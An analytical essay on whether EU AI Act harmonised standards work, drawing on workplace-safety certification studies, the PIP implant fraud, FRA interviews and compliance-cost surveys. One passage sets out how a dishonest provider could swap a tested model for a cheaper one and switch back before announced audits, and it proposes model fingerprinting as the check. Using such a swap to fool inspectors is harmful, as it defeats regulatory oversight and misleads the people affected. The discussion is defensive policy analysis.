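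We can't assume that an AI standard would achieve the same 20 per cent. When a worker is injured, the employer loses time and money and has to record the injury. The company with the CV-ranking tool loses nothing directly when the tool unfairly puts a good applicant in 34th place, and her case doesn't appear in any statistics. The workplace studies also cover companies that had passed an outside audit, whereas the CV company assesses itself.

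Researchers will struggle to repeat these studies for AI unless someone collects the data. Authorities could record which cited standards each provider followed, along with its serious incidents and the results of official tests. Incident reports alone would be misleading, because a provider with good monitoring finds more incidents. Testing registered systems at random would avoid that problem. The tests would have to start before most providers have adopted the standards, so that researchers can compare providers that follow them with those that don't.

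### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made silicone breast implants under a quality system certified by the German notified body TÜV Rheinland. Around 2000 its managers began filling some of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the required medical kind. According to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, the company kept its purchases of industrial silicone out of its books and falsified invoices to show the expected amount of medical silicone.

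The French authority received information about possible problems in 2009 and uncovered the fraud in 2010. By then more than 400,000 women worldwide may have received PIP implants, according to Medical Xpress' *German firm on trial over faulty French breast implants* (2013), and the implants ruptured unusually often. Many women could not find out whether theirs came from PIP, because countries kept poor records. Even those who knew had to have the implants removed to learn what was inside.

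TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP at its factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, announcing every visit in advance. It never physically examined an implant or audited the company's business records. Examining the invoices might not have been enough, since PIP had falsified them. Asking the supplier how much medical silicone it had delivered, and comparing that with the number of implants sold, would have been more likely to reveal the fraud.

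TÜV Rheinland argues in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that its role was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test finished products, and notes that French courts found it to be a victim of the fraud. The director of Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, told Clinica (2015) that an audit of two or three days a year could hardly detect such a scheme. Both have an interest in saying so, but the law at the time largely supported them.

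In *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a claim by a German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt. It held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records, but that they must act if they have evidence that a device may break the rules. National law determines whether a notified body must compensate patients when it fails to act.

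French courts have disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland had such evidence. The Paris appeal court found that some information could have led the company to take further measures from September 2006, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal*. In May 2023 France's supreme court overturned several appeal judgments, in whole or in part, and sent the case to the appeal court in Lyon.

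### What changed, and what could happen again

In 2013 the Commission recommended that notified bodies for medical devices make unannounced visits. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 made these visits compulsory at least once every five years and requires the notified body to test a sample of products or of the manufacturing process. For the highest-risk devices, which include breast implants, the notified body must also check, where appropriate, that the amount of material bought matches the number of products made. Manufacturers now need enough financial cover for possible claims, because PIP's bankruptcy meant that patients had to seek compensation from others.

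The AI Act did not copy all of this. It does not require notified bodies to carry out unannounced audits, or AI providers to have insurance or other cover for claims. Market surveillance authorities can inspect without warning, but the Act lets them decide when to do so.

A dishonest AI provider could copy PIP's trick quite easily. It could submit a carefully tested model for assessment, then run a cheaper one on its own servers, where customers would see only the output. It could also switch back before an announced audit.

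The composition of PIP breast implants varied so much that the EU's Scientific Committee on Emerging and Newly Identified Health Risks had difficulty finding a representative one to test. Copies of one version of an AI model, however, are identical, so an inspector can calculate a fingerprint of the model in use and compare it with that of the assessed version. This takes minutes, but the inspector needs access to the live system and some assurance that every customer gets the same version.

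Serious faults in AI will probably come from honest mistakes more often than from fraud. Quality management is better suited to mistakes, because a procedure for finding errors helps a company that wants to find them. PIP's managers knew what was wrong with their product and deliberately ignored the standards. Their case is therefore strong evidence against relying on paperwork to catch a dishonest company, but weak evidence against the contents of the standards.

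The claim that AI standards help outsiders check a provider's work is still supported mainly by argument. Bisconti and Galisai expect files with a common structure to shorten outside assessments and make assessors more consistent. The Commission could test this cheaply by giving several notified bodies the same file with deliberate faults in it. If one body found nine out of ten faults and another found three, the common structure would have done little to make assessors consistent.

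### How providers assess risks to rights

*Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), describes what companies and public bodies were doing before they had a standard to follow. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, researchers held 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts. The AI systems they discussed were in use in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain or Sweden, in areas such as recruitment, education and policing.

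None of the providers or deployers of potentially high-risk systems assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly considered data protection, technical faults and risks to the business. Some also tested for bias. Awareness of discrimination had grown since a similar study in 2020, but this did not always lead to better assessments.

People considered privacy and discrimination but often overlooked the rights closest to their own work. Nobody in the employment field mentioned the right to engage in work and choose an occupation, and nobody in education mentioned the right to education. A provider that does not think of a right will not look for ways its system could interfere with that right. People discussing the same system also sometimes disagreed about whether it was high-risk.

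The interviewees relied heavily on human oversight to reduce risks, but the experiments on automation bias give good reason to doubt that it is enough. The interviewees also had few proven alternatives, as FRA found a general lack of evidence about which measures protect rights in practice. A standard can require a provider to choose and test a measure, but it can't supply the missing evidence.

The sample is small and was not meant to represent all of Europe. It also can't show whether standards help, since there were none to follow. But it does show a lot of room for improvement, because even a basic list of rights to consider for each use would be an advance on what these organisations were doing. Such advice is optional in prEN 18228, though several interviewees expected the Act to help providers build better AI.

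FRA concludes that self-assessment works only alongside independent bodies with enough money and expertise. Its interviews support this, because a company cannot be expected to notice what it has overlooked. The agency could repeat the interviews in 2029, when providers of recruitment tools will have been under the duties for more than a year. If interviewees in employment still did not mention the right to work, the risk management standard would have failed at a fairly simple task.

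### Do standards make compliance cheaper?

The best-known figures come from *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 European organisations. These organisations had between 5 and about 4,000 staff and included the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing.

Providers expected to pay about €100,000 a year for compliance staff, and founders or managers expected to spend 10 to 20 per cent of their time on standards. A medical technology company put the cost of certification at over €200,000, and legal technology companies reported annual costs of €200,000 to €300,000. Much of this cost does not depend on how many customers a company has, so €200,000 a year comes to €4,000 per customer for a CV company that serves 50 employers and €200 for a rival that serves 1,000.

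Most of the companies said they would need about 12 months to implement a single standard, based on their experience with standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. At the time, they expected to have six to eight months for all the AI standards. The postponement has helped with EN 18286, which was cited over 13 months before the duties for the listed uses begin. A standard cited in autumn 2027 would still leave far too little time by the companies' estimate, although they can start work from the drafts.

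These are mostly forecasts by companies that had not yet seen the final standards, and companies facing a new law have a reason to quote high figures. The researchers had interests too. Kilian runs CertifAI, which tests AI systems, and sits on the board of the German AI Association. Ebel also worked at CertifAI, and Jäck worked for a policy institute linked to an investor in technology companies. The association and the investor would gain from lighter requirements, while CertifAI would gain from more demand for assessments, so the direction of any bias is unclear.

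A larger problem is that the figures do not separate the cost of following a standard from the cost of obeying the AI Act. A company that ignored every standard would still have to pay people to test and document its system. To find out whether standards save money, researchers would have to compare similar companies that did and did not use them. Kilian and colleagues describe the alternative to using standards as commissioning extensive legal and technical opinions, which could easily cost more, but they did not measure that cost.

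One of their findings does suggest where standards could save money. A manufacturer said it could document how it developed its system but did not know which methods of validating the system's performance an authority would accept. With a precise test method, companies like this would not have to pay for several kinds of evidence in the hope that one will be accepted. Such methods will have to come from the unfinished technical standards.

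### When does a mark deserve trust?

Established healthcare and legal technology providers told Kilian and colleagues that regulation could increase trust in their products. This was the providers' hope, and the researchers did not ask customers. FRA cites a survey in which 83 per cent of people in the EU considered it important for public authorities to shape AI so that it respects their rights. That shows a demand for public involvement, which a provider's own declaration may not satisfy.

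The CE marking does little to help an employer choose between two CV-ranking tools. Every high-risk system must have it, so it cannot distinguish a careful provider from one that barely meets the law or wrongly believes it does. Whether the provider followed the cited standards is more informative, because doing so is voluntary. An employer can ask to see the EU declaration of conformity, which must list any harmonised standards the provider used.

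How useful this clue is depends on who follows the standards. Suppose 80 of 100 tools on the market are good. If 48 of the good tools and 6 of the bad ones come from providers that follow the standards, the employer who picks from those 54 tools has an 89 per cent chance of getting a good one, up from 80 per cent. But if 12 of the bad tools, rather than 6, come from such providers, the chance is 48 in 60, or 80 per cent, which is no better than picking from the whole market.

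In the United States, workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001 were safer on average, partly because safer ones chose to certify. This selection makes it harder for researchers to measure the standard's effect, but it makes the certificate more useful to a buyer, who only needs to know which company is safer. In Spain, dangerous sectors had more certificates, so a buyer who compared certified and uncertified firms across all sectors could easily have been misled. PIP's certificate gave patients and surgeons unwarranted confidence in its product.

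To test trust in AI marks properly, researchers would have to vary the quality of the system as well as the label. They could give recruiters either a good or a biased CV-ranking tool, with or without a statement that the provider followed the standards, and record how often the recruiters relied on the tool. If the statement increased reliance on both tools by the same amount, it would have raised trust without helping recruiters judge which tool to trust.

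That could do harm. When the CV company estimated the remaining risk, it assumed that recruiters would read the CVs ranked below twentieth, but they might read fewer of those if a mark made them more confident in the ranking.
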